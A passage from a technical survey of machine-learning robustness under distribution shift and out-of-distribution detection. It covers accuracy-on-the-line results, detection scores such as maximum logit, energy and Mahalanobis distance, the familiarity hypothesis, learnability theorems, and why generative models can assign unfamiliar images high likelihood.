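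Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested whether accuracy on familiar data predicts accuracy after a shift. They trained more than 3,000 models of many kinds, converted each accuracy from a percentage into a number of standard deviations (the transformation Φ⁻¹), and plotted the two accuracies against each other. For most shifts, the models fell close to a straight line. On a remake of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the line accounted for 99.7% of the variation among 1,060 models. Changing a model's size, its training time or the amount of familiar training data moved it along the line but not off it.

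Their theory starts from two categories whose inputs form round clouds of points. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds' centres by α and their spread by γ, and also moves the centres in a random direction. For a linear classifier in many dimensions:

Φ⁻¹(accuracy after the shift) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(accuracy before)

With a slope of 0.7, a model with 90% accuracy before the shift would have about 82% after it, and one with 99% would have about 95%. Better models lose less accuracy, even without special training for robustness.

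The result depends on the shift's direction being unrelated to what the model has learned. This condition fails when a model relies on a spurious feature, because the shift removes that feature. The tissue slides were Miller and colleagues' clearest exception to the line. Models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% to 95% at the new one, where staining and imaging differed, so the usual test was almost no help in choosing a model. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the relationship, so that models with higher accuracy on familiar data do worse after the shift.

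### Pretrained models in 2025 and 2026

Developers now usually start from a model pretrained on a very large dataset, often gathered from the web. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that ImageNet-C no longer tests such models on anything unfamiliar, because the web is full of blurred and compressed photographs. They designed six artificial distortions that should be rare even on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of smaller pictures or covering it with stickers, and tested 58 models on 16 broad categories.

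One large model had 99.8% accuracy on the undistorted photographs, 45.2% on mosaics and 24.6% on stickers. After further training on the same distortions, it reached 80.6% and 67.4%, so the distorted images still contained much of the information it needed. Nineteen people also took the test. The best models roughly matched the best person on three distortions and clearly did better on the other three. Li and colleagues take this as evidence of real progress on unexpected input. But the models often made mistakes on different images than people did, and Li and colleagues think the models probably use background pixels as well as the object. If so, some of the models' advantage may depend on cues that won't be reliable in other settings.

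Familiar corruptions still reduce accuracy. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) reports that a glass-like blur reduces the ImageNet accuracy of CLIP, a model trained on captioned web images, by 9.4%. Making a model larger doesn't seem to be enough to solve the problem. *CNS-Bench* (2025) reports that larger versions of one network lost less accuracy as images changed, but their higher accuracy on familiar images fully explained this, as Miller and colleagues' line would predict.

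The gaps are larger in specialised fields. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models for satellite images, cites EarthShift, a benchmark that tested eight such models on new places, sensors and periods. Pretraining on satellite images made them no more robust than models pretrained on ordinary photographs, and performance fell by roughly 15% to 20% for all of them. In the study's own tests, the models pretrained on satellite images were also more overconfident under every corruption at every severity.

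*Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) examines models that recognise blood cells in images from different scanners. All of them had an accuracy between 0.98 and 0.997 on the familiar scanner, so the researchers couldn't use that score to tell which would cope with another scanner. In a controlled test of the effect of exposure, they fine-tuned a general vision model with no blood-cell training on one scanner's images and tested it on several scanners. Its score rose most on the scanner used for fine-tuning. A published model may therefore look robust to a scanner because its training data included images from that scanner.

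### Rewording problems for language models

A language model is brittle if its performance changes when someone rewords a problem or alters details that don't matter. For example, changing Sophie's name to Maria in a problem about apples should not affect whether the model solves it. GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark from 2024, turned 100 grade-school arithmetic problems into templates and filled in new numbers. Its developers and others also added irrelevant quantities. According to *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026), this work showed that the models' mathematical reasoning was fragile.

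Scores can fall after such a change for several reasons. New numbers can make the arithmetic harder, and some altered problems are no longer equivalent to the originals. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) therefore separates renaming the symbols in a problem, which leaves the answer the same, from rewriting the problem's core while keeping the plan of the proof. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applies seven families of changes at five strengths to the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic and keeps only the versions that pass a validity check. Since the right answer stays the same, any loss of accuracy counts as fragility.

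Recent results depend heavily on the model and the task. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that word-level changes made scores on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, collapse almost completely. The models had copied the altered words into their code, which then failed to run, so the low scores are weak evidence about how well the models reason. On grade-school arithmetic, one open model, Qwen-32B, did much worse when the testers padded the problem with extra text. Another, Llama-3.3-70B, was fairly stable and improved under some changes.

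Stronger models seem to cope better. The *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* applies 13 textual alterations to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and the current version of *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* reports that frontier models were largely resilient to them. But these alterations differ from those of 2024, so the two findings don't establish a trend. To measure one, somebody would have to test successive generations of models with the same alterations, applied to fresh problems each time in case the old ones had entered the training data.

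### Whether broader training is shrinking the problem

The case for optimism is that broad training makes unfamiliar inputs familiar. For a model trained on millions of blurred photographs, an out-of-focus picture is no longer a shift in the data. Where Miller and colleagues' linear relationship between accuracy on the original and shifted data holds, better models also lose less accuracy. The best models now match people at recognizing images distorted in deliberately strange ways. Broad training may also make new kinds of objects easier to handle. Dietterich thinks a one-wheeled board would still be novel to a broadly trained model, but that the model should have the features to distinguish it from known objects.

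Yang and colleagues reply that even extremely large models are still limited by their training data, and that an open world keeps producing rare cases and changes of domain. The reply is strongest for novel categories and concept shift. X-rays from 2018 don't show what COVID-19 looks like, however many are collected, and an archive doesn't contain a diagnostic rule that a hospital has yet to adopt. The reply is also fairly strong for specialised instruments, whose images are scarce on the web.

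Both sides could be right, because they are partly counting different things. Errors can become much rarer overall while a larger share of them comes from situations nobody prepared for. Suppose 2% of cases in use are truly new and a model gets 80% of those wrong. If better training cuts its error rate on the other cases from 10% to 1%, its overall error rate falls from 11.4% to about 2.6%, but new cases then account for 62% of the errors, up from 14%.

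Researchers still disagree about whether broad training also lowers that 80%. Results from Miller and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on what the extra data contain. Pretraining on ImageNet moved the camera-trap models off the usual line but left satellite models on it. Miller and colleagues conjecture that ImageNet's varied viewpoints help with new camera positions but not with satellite images, which are all taken from above.

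Researchers could test this directly by training otherwise identical models on data from growing numbers of hospitals or scanners, always leaving some out. Accuracy on the ones left out should keep rising if breadth gives general robustness. If it mostly gives familiarity, the gains should be limited to the ones included, as they mainly were in the small blood-cell experiment. Testing the effect of novelty itself would require cases that did not exist when training ended, such as new products or diseases. A second model trained with examples of these cases would show how much of any shortfall came from novelty and how much from difficulty, as the added fields did for wheat. If that shortfall shrank from one generation of models to the next, the result would support the optimists. Benchmarks built from old photographs can't settle the question, because a high score may only mean that the model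 was trained on similar images.

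## How unfamiliar inputs are detected

Even a broadly trained model will sometimes receive inputs unlike anything in its training data. A detector has to identify these inputs while the system is running, usually without having been trained on examples of them. Detectors differ in what their anomaly scores measure and in what data their developers had.

### Four tasks with overlapping names

Researchers work on this problem under at least four names and don't always use them consistently. The table gives common meanings.

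| Task | Training examples | Required output |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | Normal examples without labels | Normal or anomalous |
| Novelty detection | Normal examples, usually without labels | Known or new kind of thing |
| Open-set recognition | Examples labelled with the known categories | A known category, or "unknown" |
| OOD detection | Usually the same labelled examples | Inside or outside the training distribution, often with a category for inputs judged to be inside |

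A factory that photographs glass bottles can train an anomaly detector using only pictures of sound bottles. *OOD detection II*, a tutorial from RBC Borealis, a Canadian bank's research institute, explains that such training data are clean but unlabelled, whereas open-set recognition starts from labelled examples. A badly lit picture of a sound bottle might count as an anomaly but not a novelty, because the bottle is of a known kind.

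The insect classifier needs open-set recognition because it must both label familiar insects and reject twigs. *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023) formalizes the difficulty. An ordinary classifier estimates p(y | x, y ∈ F), the probability of each label assuming the input belongs to the set of familiar categories F, so a separate score is needed to test that assumption.

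Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection differs from open-set recognition mainly in how researchers test it. They test open-set recognition by holding back some categories of a single dataset from training, but for OOD detection they usually take the unfamiliar images from another dataset, made with different cameras or processing. Garrepalli (2022) suggests in *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection* that this may make OOD tests easier, though nobody had compared the two kinds of test systematically. For example, a detector trained on laboratory photographs of stoneflies might reject web photographs of moths because of their leafy backgrounds, yet still accept an unknown kind of stonefly.

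### Scores from a classifier's output

An image classifier has two parts. The encoder E turns an image x into a list of numbers z = E(x), called features. The last layer then computes a raw score for each known category k, called a logit, by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results:

ℓ_k = Σ_j w_jk z_j

The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

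p_k = exp(ℓ_k) / Σ_i exp(ℓ_i)

Hendrycks and Gimpel's 2017 baseline uses the classifier's highest softmax probability. The anomaly score is A(x) = −max_k p_k, so an input is suspect if the classifier gives no class a high probability. Bendale and Boult had already found in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) that a threshold on softmax probability improved open-set recognition somewhat but did not deal with fooling images, which are meaningless patterns that a network classifies with high confidence.

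The maximum logit leaves out the softmax step, so that A(x) = −max_k ℓ_k. The energy score combines all the logits through the denominator of the softmax:

A(x) = −log Σ_k exp(ℓ_k)

These scores can disagree. The table illustrates this with four sets of invented logits for a classifier with three categories. The last column gives the logarithm without its minus sign, so a lower number in any column means a more anomalous input.

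| Logits | Maximum softmax | Maximum logit | Log of softmax denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 2, 1) | 0.997 | 8 | 8.00 |
| (3, −3, −4) | 0.997 | 3 | 3.00 |
| (6, 0, 0) | 0.995 | 6 | 6.00 |
| (5, 5, 5) | 0.333 | 5 | 6.10 |

Subtracting 5 from each logit in the first row gives the second row. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the two inputs get the same confidence. But the first input matches a known category strongly, while the second matches all three poorly, though one better than the others. The maximum logit and the energy score both preserve this difference between the inputs.

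The last two rows show how energy differs from the maximum logit. An input with logits of (5, 5, 5) could be an insect that resembles three known species equally. Softmax ranks it as by far the least familiar of the four inputs, although the only difficulty may be choosing between known species. Energy combines all three logits and ranks the input as slightly more familiar than (6, 0, 0), whereas the maximum logit ranks it as slightly less familiar. When one logit is well above the rest, energy and the maximum logit are almost equal.

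### Distances from the training data

Another family of scores measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training images. The Mahalanobis method calculates the average features μ_k of each category, along with a covariance matrix Σ that records how much the features vary and how they vary together within categories. The score is the distance to the nearest average:

A(x) = min_k (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k)

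If the features vary independently, the score is the sum of the squared differences from the average, each divided by that feature's variance. Suppose one feature has a variance of 4 and another a variance of 0.25. Moving 2 units away from the average adds 1 to the score for the first feature and 16 for the second, because a difference of that size is rare in the second.

The Mahalanobis detector assumes that every category forms a cloud of the same shape. Nearest-neighbour detectors avoid this assumption by storing the features of the training images and measuring the distance from z to the closest one, or the average distance to the k closest. Local outlier factor also divides by the distances between those neighbours and their own neighbours, so that a gap counts for more in a dense region. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient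 Out-of-Distribution detection*, describe the trade-off between the two approaches. A Mahalanobis detector needs only a few averages and one matrix but may fit the data badly, while a nearest-neighbour detector can follow any shape but has to keep and search a large store of features.

One method divides each category's training images into clusters and records the lowest and highest value of each monitored quantity in each cluster. For a new image, it counts the values that fall outside the ranges of the best-fitting cluster in the predicted category.

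### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image x into a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild it as x̂. For an image with n pixel values, the anomaly score is the average squared error:

A(x) = (1/n) Σ_i (x_i − x̂_i)²

A network trained on images of roads should reproduce road images well and other scenes badly. Dietterich gives an early example, the 1992 self-driving van NavLab. A single network predicted the van's steering angle and reproduced the camera image, and a poor reproduction was a reason not to trust the predicted angle.

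The compressed list has to be the right length. If it is too long, the network learns a general way of compressing images and rebuilds unfamiliar ones well too. Dietterich says very few people can get the method to work. On handwritten digits, Garrepalli obtained AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.98 with two versions of an autoencoder. On the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, the figures were 0.58 and 0.61. Each dataset was tested with only one choice of known and novel categories, but the gap is large. Garrepalli suspects that complicated backgrounds are part of the reason, and that errors in individual pixels are only weakly related to what an image depicts.

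Models that estimate the probability of an entire image have had a related problem. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) reports that advanced models trained on CIFAR-10 may assign higher probability to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. A detector that flags improbable images would then accept the house numbers and reject some of the familiar photographs.

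### Training on outliers

All the methods so far can work without examples of unfamiliar inputs. Outlier exposure, the method that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, instead adds a large collection of images or texts that do not belong to the known categories. In its usual form for classifiers, training minimises

average of −log p_y(x) over known examples − λ × average of H(p(x′)) over outliers

The first term rewards a high probability for the correct label y. H is the entropy of the probabilities, −Σ_k p_k log p_k, which is highest when they are all equal, and λ sets how much the outliers count. With three categories, H is about 0.02 for the logits (8, 2, 1) and 1.10 for (5, 5, 5). Training therefore pushes the classifier to give similar probabilities to every category when it receives an outlier, which makes low softmax confidence a better sign that an input is unfamiliar.

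Hendrycks and colleagues report significant improvements in detection on language tasks and on small and large image tasks, including for kinds of anomaly absent from the added collection. The method also reduced the problem with house numbers. The benefit depends on what the collection contains, and they identify which of its characteristics improve detection. Garrepalli left the method out because no such collection was available for the problems in that study. A developer of an insect classifier could easily photograph leaves and twigs, but would find it harder to collect examples of undiscovered stonefly species.

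### Tests on held-back categories

The low figures for isolation forest in Dietterich's 2024 talk come from Garrepalli's experiment, which split the 100 categories of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, into 80 known and 20 novel ones. Averaged over five such splits, the AUROC was 0.717 for the maximum logit, 0.675 for maximum softmax probability, 0.510 for isolation forest and 0.441 for local outlier factor.

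Garrepalli also trained "oracle" detectors on labelled examples of the novel categories, to find out how much of the failure was due to the scores. No real detector has these examples, so the oracle's result estimates how much useful information the features contain. On the best features, from a network trained both to classify images and to rebuild them, the maximum logit scored 0.724 and the oracle 0.828. Training the network itself on all 100 categories raised the oracle's score only to 0.857. On CIFAR-10, with six known categories, the same three figures were 0.787, 0.983 and 0.997. The features therefore contained most of the information when there were few known categories, and the scores did not make full use of it, but with 80 known categories the features were a problem too. Garrepalli's explanation is that the more categories a network is trained on, the more likely a novel object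 is to share features with one of them.

However, the networks in this experiment were weak, which probably lowered their detection scores. Those trained on CIFAR-100 correctly classified only about 56% to 58% of images from known categories, against a published best of around 75%. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) found that accuracy on known categories and detection of novel ones are highly correlated across several datasets, training objectives and network designs. They also found that the plain maximum logit performed as well as specialised methods when networks were trained carefully with standard techniques, such as varying the images and adjusting the learning rate over time. One of their networks had an accuracy of 94.6% on six CIFAR-10 categories and an AUROC of 0.877 for detecting the other four. In Garrepalli's version of that task, standard networks had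 an accuracy of about 86% and an AUROC of 0.776.

*The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) compared the scores on several datasets. "Easy" and "hard" refer to how much the novel categories resemble the known ones.

| Score | CIFAR-10, 6 known and 4 novel | CIFAR-100, 10 known and 10 novel | ImageNet, easy | ImageNet, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 0.883 | 0.757 | 0.818 | 0.732 |
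| Maximum softmax | 0.878 | 0.726 | 0.785 | 0.718 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.597 | 0.540 | 0.635 | 0.515 |

The advantage of the maximum logit over softmax is small. On the two CIFAR sets, it is less than the variation between different choices of categories, and the ImageNet figures come from one run each. The gap between these two methods and the Mahalanobis method is much too large to dismiss for these reasons.

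### The familiarity hypothesis

Dietterich and Guyer explain the gap by what a network learns. Its features mostly detect patterns that help distinguish the known categories, and their output is positive when the pattern is present and zero when it is absent. A novel object contains fewer of these patterns, so it activates fewer features and all its logits tend to be low. Under this familiarity hypothesis, from Dietterich's 2024 talk, the maximum logit mainly detects the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones.

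In one CIFAR-10 network, an image from a known category activated about 10 features above a certain level, while a novel image activated about 6. Training moves the known categories outwards into separate clusters, but most novel images stay near the centre, so a method that looks for remote points can miss them. In a simple example, images of one category have average features of (10, 0) and those of another (0, 10). A novel image that weakly activates both features, at (3, 3), is 7.6 units from the nearest average. An unusually clear image of the first category, at (18, 0), is 8 units away, so a method based on distance alone would rate the clear image as more unfamiliar. If each category's logit is simply its own feature, the novel image has a maximum logit of 3 and the clear image 18, so the low maximum logit correctly identifies the novel image.

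To test the hypothesis, Dietterich and Guyer trained a classifier on eight kinds of object, including birds, dogs and trains, and held back seven others, such as cats and buses. They took photographs of the known kinds, blurred the object while leaving the background sharp, and recorded how each feature's activation changed. If the activation fell, the feature must have been responding to something on the object, and they called it a presence feature. The activations of a smaller group, which they called absence features, rose instead.

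They then measured how each group affected the top logit for 857 photographs of novel objects. A logit could be low because features that count towards the category were missing, or because unfamiliar parts of the object activated features that count against it. In the photograph with the lowest top logit, missing presence features that count towards the category lowered the logit by 6.2 points, out of a total of 7.5 for all the features that blurring had affected. Presence features that count against the category lowered it by only 0.13. Across all the photographs, the presence features that count towards the category accounted for nearly all the variation in the score. Blurring left the object's outline visible, so the experiment may have overlooked some features that respond to shape.

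The hypothesis also predicts that hiding a familiar object will cause a false alarm. When known objects were blurred, the AUROC for distinguishing them from sharp novel ones fell from 0.67 to 0.54, close to chance. It further predicts that training on extra categories will help, even if the system never has to recognise them, because it produces more informative features. Adding 80 categories to the training of a network with 10 known ones raised the AUROC of the maximum logit on CIFAR-100 from 0.757 to 0.886. Even with this extra training, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of only 0.588.

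Dietterich's example of an elephant with wings is hard for this kind of detector because the "elephant" logit is high and the wings activate no features that would lower it. A photograph of a familiar object next to a novel one causes the same failure. Dietterich and Guyer suggest finding the separate objects first and scoring each on its own, which would help with the two objects but not with the winged elephant. They also propose a detector for generally interesting regions of an image. A region that looks interesting but activates few known features could be a sign of novelty, so this method might detect the wings.

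Classifiers can confidently mistake an unknown insect for a similar known species. *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition* (2024) calls this kind of mistake the "familiarity trap".

### Benchmarks and changing rankings

By 2022, researchers had published dozens of detection methods, often testing them on different data. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) say in *OpenOOD* that this often led to unfair comparisons, and they put more than 30 methods into one code library with common tests. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) extends the tests to ImageNet and adds full-spectrum detection, in which the detector also receives altered images of known categories and should accept them. A detector that rejects every photograph taken in snow might do well on an ordinary out-of-distribution test but badly on a full-spectrum test.

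No method performed best on all the OpenOOD benchmarks. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, tried to find out why. They compared 22 detection scores on two main types of network and sorted the unfamiliar images into near, middle and far groups by their similarity to the training data. They counted known images only if the classifier had labelled them correctly, so that flagging ordinary mistakes would not improve a score's results.

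With convolutional networks trained from scratch, energy and the maximum logit were among the best scores for near images. For more distant images, the best scores were mostly geometric, such as the distance from the features to the boundaries between categories. With pretrained vision transformers, scores based on reconstruction did best on the middle and far groups. These scores rebuild the features rather than the pixels, using the main directions in which the training features vary, and treat whatever is left over as the sign of an anomaly. Reconstruction, the idea behind the autoencoder, therefore works better on some networks' features than Garrepalli found it to work on photographs.

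The Mahalanobis method also does much better on ImageNet in a later version that first scales every feature list to the same length. On the invented features above, scaling moves the clear image and its category's average to the same point, (1, 0), and leaves the novel image 0.77 away. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier therefore attribute the method's earlier failure on ImageNet largely to the raw features. In their additional tests on ImageNet models, the scaled version was the best score in 34% of comparisons and the original in 6%. Dietterich and Guyer's results still show that raw distances fail, but they no longer justify giving up on distance-based methods.

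How a network is trained affects how well detectors work on it, even if its design stays the same. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier describe an earlier study by Krumpl and colleagues that tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of one network, ResNet-50. No detector was best for every version. Average AUROC rose with accuracy at first, then fell slightly for training methods that raise accuracy by blending images. This limits Vaze and colleagues' finding, since a change that improves a classifier can make its detector slightly worse.

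A developer would like to know which score to use before any unfamiliar inputs arrive. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier try to predict this from how tightly and evenly a network's features cluster by category. They fitted the prediction to one convolutional network, VGG-13, and used it to shortlist about 8 of 22 scores for another, ResNet-18. The gap between the best shortlisted score and the ideal choice was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for the strongest single fixed score. Some of that gain comes from being allowed several scores instead of one, although random shortlists of the same size did worse. On 47 ImageNet models and on the pretrained transformers, random shortlists did about as well as the predicted ones, so the method isn't yet a general guide.

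Average results can also hide differences between known categories. *GHOST* reports that open-set performance can vary widely from one category to another, so it models the features of each category separately. A stream survey's classifier could have a good overall AUROC and still accept most of the unfamiliar insects that resemble one known species.

### Detectors built on vision-language models

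Vision-language models such as CLIP allow developers to build a detector without training a classifier. CLIP converts both images and text into lists of numbers and gives matching pairs similar ones. The developer writes a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" for each known category. Maximum concept matching, a widely used baseline, then compares the image I(x) with each phrase T_k by cosine similarity, a measure of whether two lists point in the same direction:

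p_k = exp(cos(I(x), T_k)/τ) / Σ_i exp(cos(I(x), T_i)/τ)

The detector flags the image if the largest p_k is below a threshold. The constant τ controls how much small differences in similarity affect the p_k. Because the p_k come from another softmax, they also stay the same when all the similarities drop by the same amount, as in the example of (8, 2, 1) and (3, −3, −4).

In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) tested this baseline by treating ImageNet's categories as known and four outside collections of wildlife, scenes and textures as unfamiliar. With one version of CLIP, its AUROC averaged 0.908. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the ImageNet photographs, it also accepted 42% of the outside images.

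The paper's method averages the scores from several layers of the network instead of using only the last. It chooses the combination of layers that gives known images the most concentrated scores, so it needs no outside images. The average share of outside images accepted fell to 31%, and the AUROC rose to 0.935. For individual collections, the share fell from 57% to 26% for textures but rose from 37% to 46% for one set of scenes. Combining layers consistently improved CLIP's results but barely changed those of transformers trained as ordinary classifiers.

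Other detectors add text about what an image does not show. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Positive and Negative Prompt Supervision Using Large Language Models*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use a language model to list visible features that distinguish similar categories. For tigers, it might list striped fur, which is then used in a positive description of "tiger" and a negative description of "wolf", such as "a photo of a wolf with no striped fur". Because CLIP's text encoder may not represent the word "no" properly, they adjust the descriptions through further training, then use them to improve an energy-based detector. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, AUROC was higher than the best earlier method's by 4.4 points for textures and 4.0 for scenes, but only 1.1 for CIFAR-10, whose small photographs of animals and vehicles are the most like CIFAR-100's.

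In these systems, the known categories are the ones on the developer's list, and CLIP's training data probably included many of the "outside" animals, scenes and textures. The detector therefore mostly has to separate things on the list from unlisted things that were also in the training data. Being able to do this is enough to reject a leaf in a sample of stoneflies, but it is weaker evidence of how the detector would handle objects absent from both the list and the training data, such as a vehicle invented after training ended.

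## Why no detector catches every unfamiliar input

None of the detectors described so far was the best on every test, and part of the reason is mathematical. A detector learns from normal inputs, and these don't determine what unfamiliar inputs will look like. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that no method can guarantee better results than chance without assumptions about which unfamiliar inputs matter. For any detector, a new category could consist entirely of inputs that it scores as normal.

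A detector needs to catch only the categories of unfamiliar input that will turn up, not every conceivable one. Any guarantee about the detector therefore depends on an assumption about which categories those will be.

### When a detector can learn from familiar examples alone

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, the extended version of a 2022 conference paper, study which assumptions are enough. They call detection learnable if some training procedure gets as close as desired to the best available rule as the number of training examples grows. It must do this for every combination of known and novel inputs under consideration, and at a rate that holds for all of them. Their first impossibility theorem allows any combination at all. The argument runs roughly as follows:

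1. The procedure receives only known inputs during training.
2. Some inputs could be either known or novel.
3. The best way to treat these inputs depends on how common novel ones are.
4. The training examples contain no information about that.

Suppose 10% of known insects and 50% of novel objects produce images so blurred that nobody could tell the two groups apart. If 1% of all inputs are novel, accepting the blurred images causes errors on 0.5% of inputs and rejecting them causes errors on 9.9%, so the system should accept them. If half of all inputs are novel, accepting them causes errors on 25% and rejecting them causes errors on 5%, so it should reject them. The training set is the same in both cases, so any procedure will choose badly in at least one. AUROC does not depend on how common novel inputs are, but Fang and colleagues prove a similar result for it. When two kinds of novel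 object resemble different groups of known ones, no single ranking of inputs is best against both.

Fang and colleagues show that detection can be unlearnable even if the second premise is false and known and novel inputs never overlap, as with sharp photographs of twigs and stoneflies. Their theorem assumes that the model can flag any given input as novel, that there is no upper limit on how many inputs it may accept, and that its VC dimension is finite. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that a family of rules can label in every possible way, and it is finite for ordinary neural networks. Any finite set of examples has gaps between them, and the model can't tell from the examples alone whether a gap contains known insects that haven't turned up yet or a new species.

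Detection becomes learnable again under some further conditions. One set requires that only finitely many different inputs are possible and that the model is flexible enough to divide them in almost any way. Digital photographs technically meet the first requirement, but the number of possible images of CIFAR-10's size has about 7,400 digits, so this result offers little reassurance about training sets of realistic size. Another set requires that some rule makes no errors and that known and novel inputs together cover the whole space without leaving any part too sparse, which means there must be novel inputs wherever known ones are missing.

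A more practical condition is that known and novel inputs are more than some distance τ apart. Fang and colleagues show that a nearest-neighbour detector then approaches the best possible result, provided the input space is bounded and the known categories are learnable. They use this to explain why detectors succeed on "far" tests, such as telling photographs of objects from handwritten digits. In "near" tests, known and novel inputs may overlap, and it is an open question when such cases are learnable. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

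Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reply that part of this pessimism comes from the definition of learnability, which requires a sample size fixed in advance that works for every distribution. They also consider a weaker requirement: the procedure must eventually succeed, but it may need more data for some distributions than for others. The table shows their results when known and novel inputs don't overlap.

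| Further assumption | Learnable with enough data? | Sample size known in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Gap of more than τ | Yes | Yes, if the known inputs fit in a region of limited size |
| Smoothly varying density of known or of novel inputs | Yes | Yes, on the same condition |
| Known inputs form a convex region, one without dents or holes | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
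| Convex region, and known inputs have a density | Yes | No, even in a region of limited size |

The result in the first row disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues, so the weaker requirement isn't enough by itself to make detection possible. The second row corresponds to a simple detector by Garov and Chaudhuri, which accepts an input only if it would not be novel in any situation consistent with the training examples. With a gap of τ, the detector accepts everything within distance τ of a training example and rejects the rest.

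Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties of this kind. However, known inputs can't be used to determine the value of τ. It will be large for leaves in a sample of stoneflies but may be tiny for an undescribed stonefly species.

### Why unfamiliar images can have a higher likelihood

Estimating how probable each input is under the training distribution, p(x), and flagging the improbable ones may not avoid these difficulties, because models trained on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles may rate photographs of house numbers as more probable than CIFAR-10 images. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) investigated this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* using Glow, a model that converts an image reversibly into numbers that should follow a bell curve. This lets it compute the image's exact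 probability density, or likelihood.

Likelihood is measured here in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood. After training on CIFAR-10, Glow assigned a higher likelihood to house numbers, which averaged 2.39, than to new CIFAR-10 images, which averaged 3.46. Over the 3,072 values in each image, the difference comes to about 3,300 bits. Glow trained on pictures of clothing also assigned a higher likelihood to handwritten digits (1.83) than to new clothing (2.96). Two other types of generative model showed the same effect, and averaging five separately trained copies of Glow made almost no difference. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign a higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images.

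Part of the explanation is variance. Under a bell curve with mean m and variance s², the log-likelihood of a value x is a constant minus (x − m)²/(2s²). For data with the same mean and variance v, the average is the constant minus v/(2s²), so data that vary less have a higher average likelihood. House numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10, but their variance is 11% to 21% smaller, depending on the colour channel. Nalisnick and colleagues extend this reasoning to a simplified version of Glow and find that house numbers should have a higher average likelihood than CIFAR-10 whatever parameter values training produces. Their calculation is an approximation, but it correctly predicts that making images greyer raises their likelihood. Images of a single uniform colour had the highest likelihood.

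This seems paradoxical because the model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates anything like a house number. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), Nalisnick and colleagues propose resolving the paradox by distinguishing the most probable single outcome from the outcomes that usually occur. For example, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, which is about 11 million times as likely as any particular sequence with 60 heads. But more than 10²⁸ sequences have 60 heads and only one has 100, so 100 heads will almost never occur. The outcomes that usually occur are called the typical set.

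For a standard bell curve in d dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, but nearly all samples lie at a distance of about √d from it. With 3,072 dimensions, this is about 55 standard deviations. If the centre is a plain grey image, the samples never look plain grey. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore flag inputs whose likelihood is unusual in either direction. Their test takes a batch of M inputs and computes

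|average of −log p(x) over the batch − H|

where H is the average of −log p(x) over the training data. It raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold set with held-out familiar images. The test caught the unfamiliar images in several of the difficult cases. Its weakness is that unfamiliar data pass if their typical set lies inside the model's own, and results for the same two datasets varied drastically between types of model.

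Zhang and colleagues reject this explanation and attribute detection failures to errors in the model's estimate of the training distribution. They find it implausible that the unfamiliar images of interest have high density under the true distribution. Images of house numbers should be almost impossible under the process that produced CIFAR-10, so a perfect model would give them a likelihood near zero. On their account, very small estimation errors can make detection fail even when familiar and unfamiliar data do not overlap.

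Evidence about what the models learn supports the critics of typicality. According to *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, models like Glow mostly learn how neighbouring pixels relate to each other, which is much the same in any photograph. However, *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) points out that a score motivated by typicality does better on several benchmarks.

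The two explanations may be compatible. A model can overestimate the density around images of house numbers and still almost never generate one, because the region they occupy is so thin. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) describes how a model can give simple images a very high density but little total probability, because they can vary in fewer independent ways. The paper's detector combines the likelihood with an estimate of how many ways an input can vary locally. Under either explanation, a high likelihood alone is poor evidence that an input is familiar.

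### Uncertain, distant and unknown

Even a perfect estimate of p(x) would not be enough. By Bayes' rule, the odds that x is unfamiliar are proportional to

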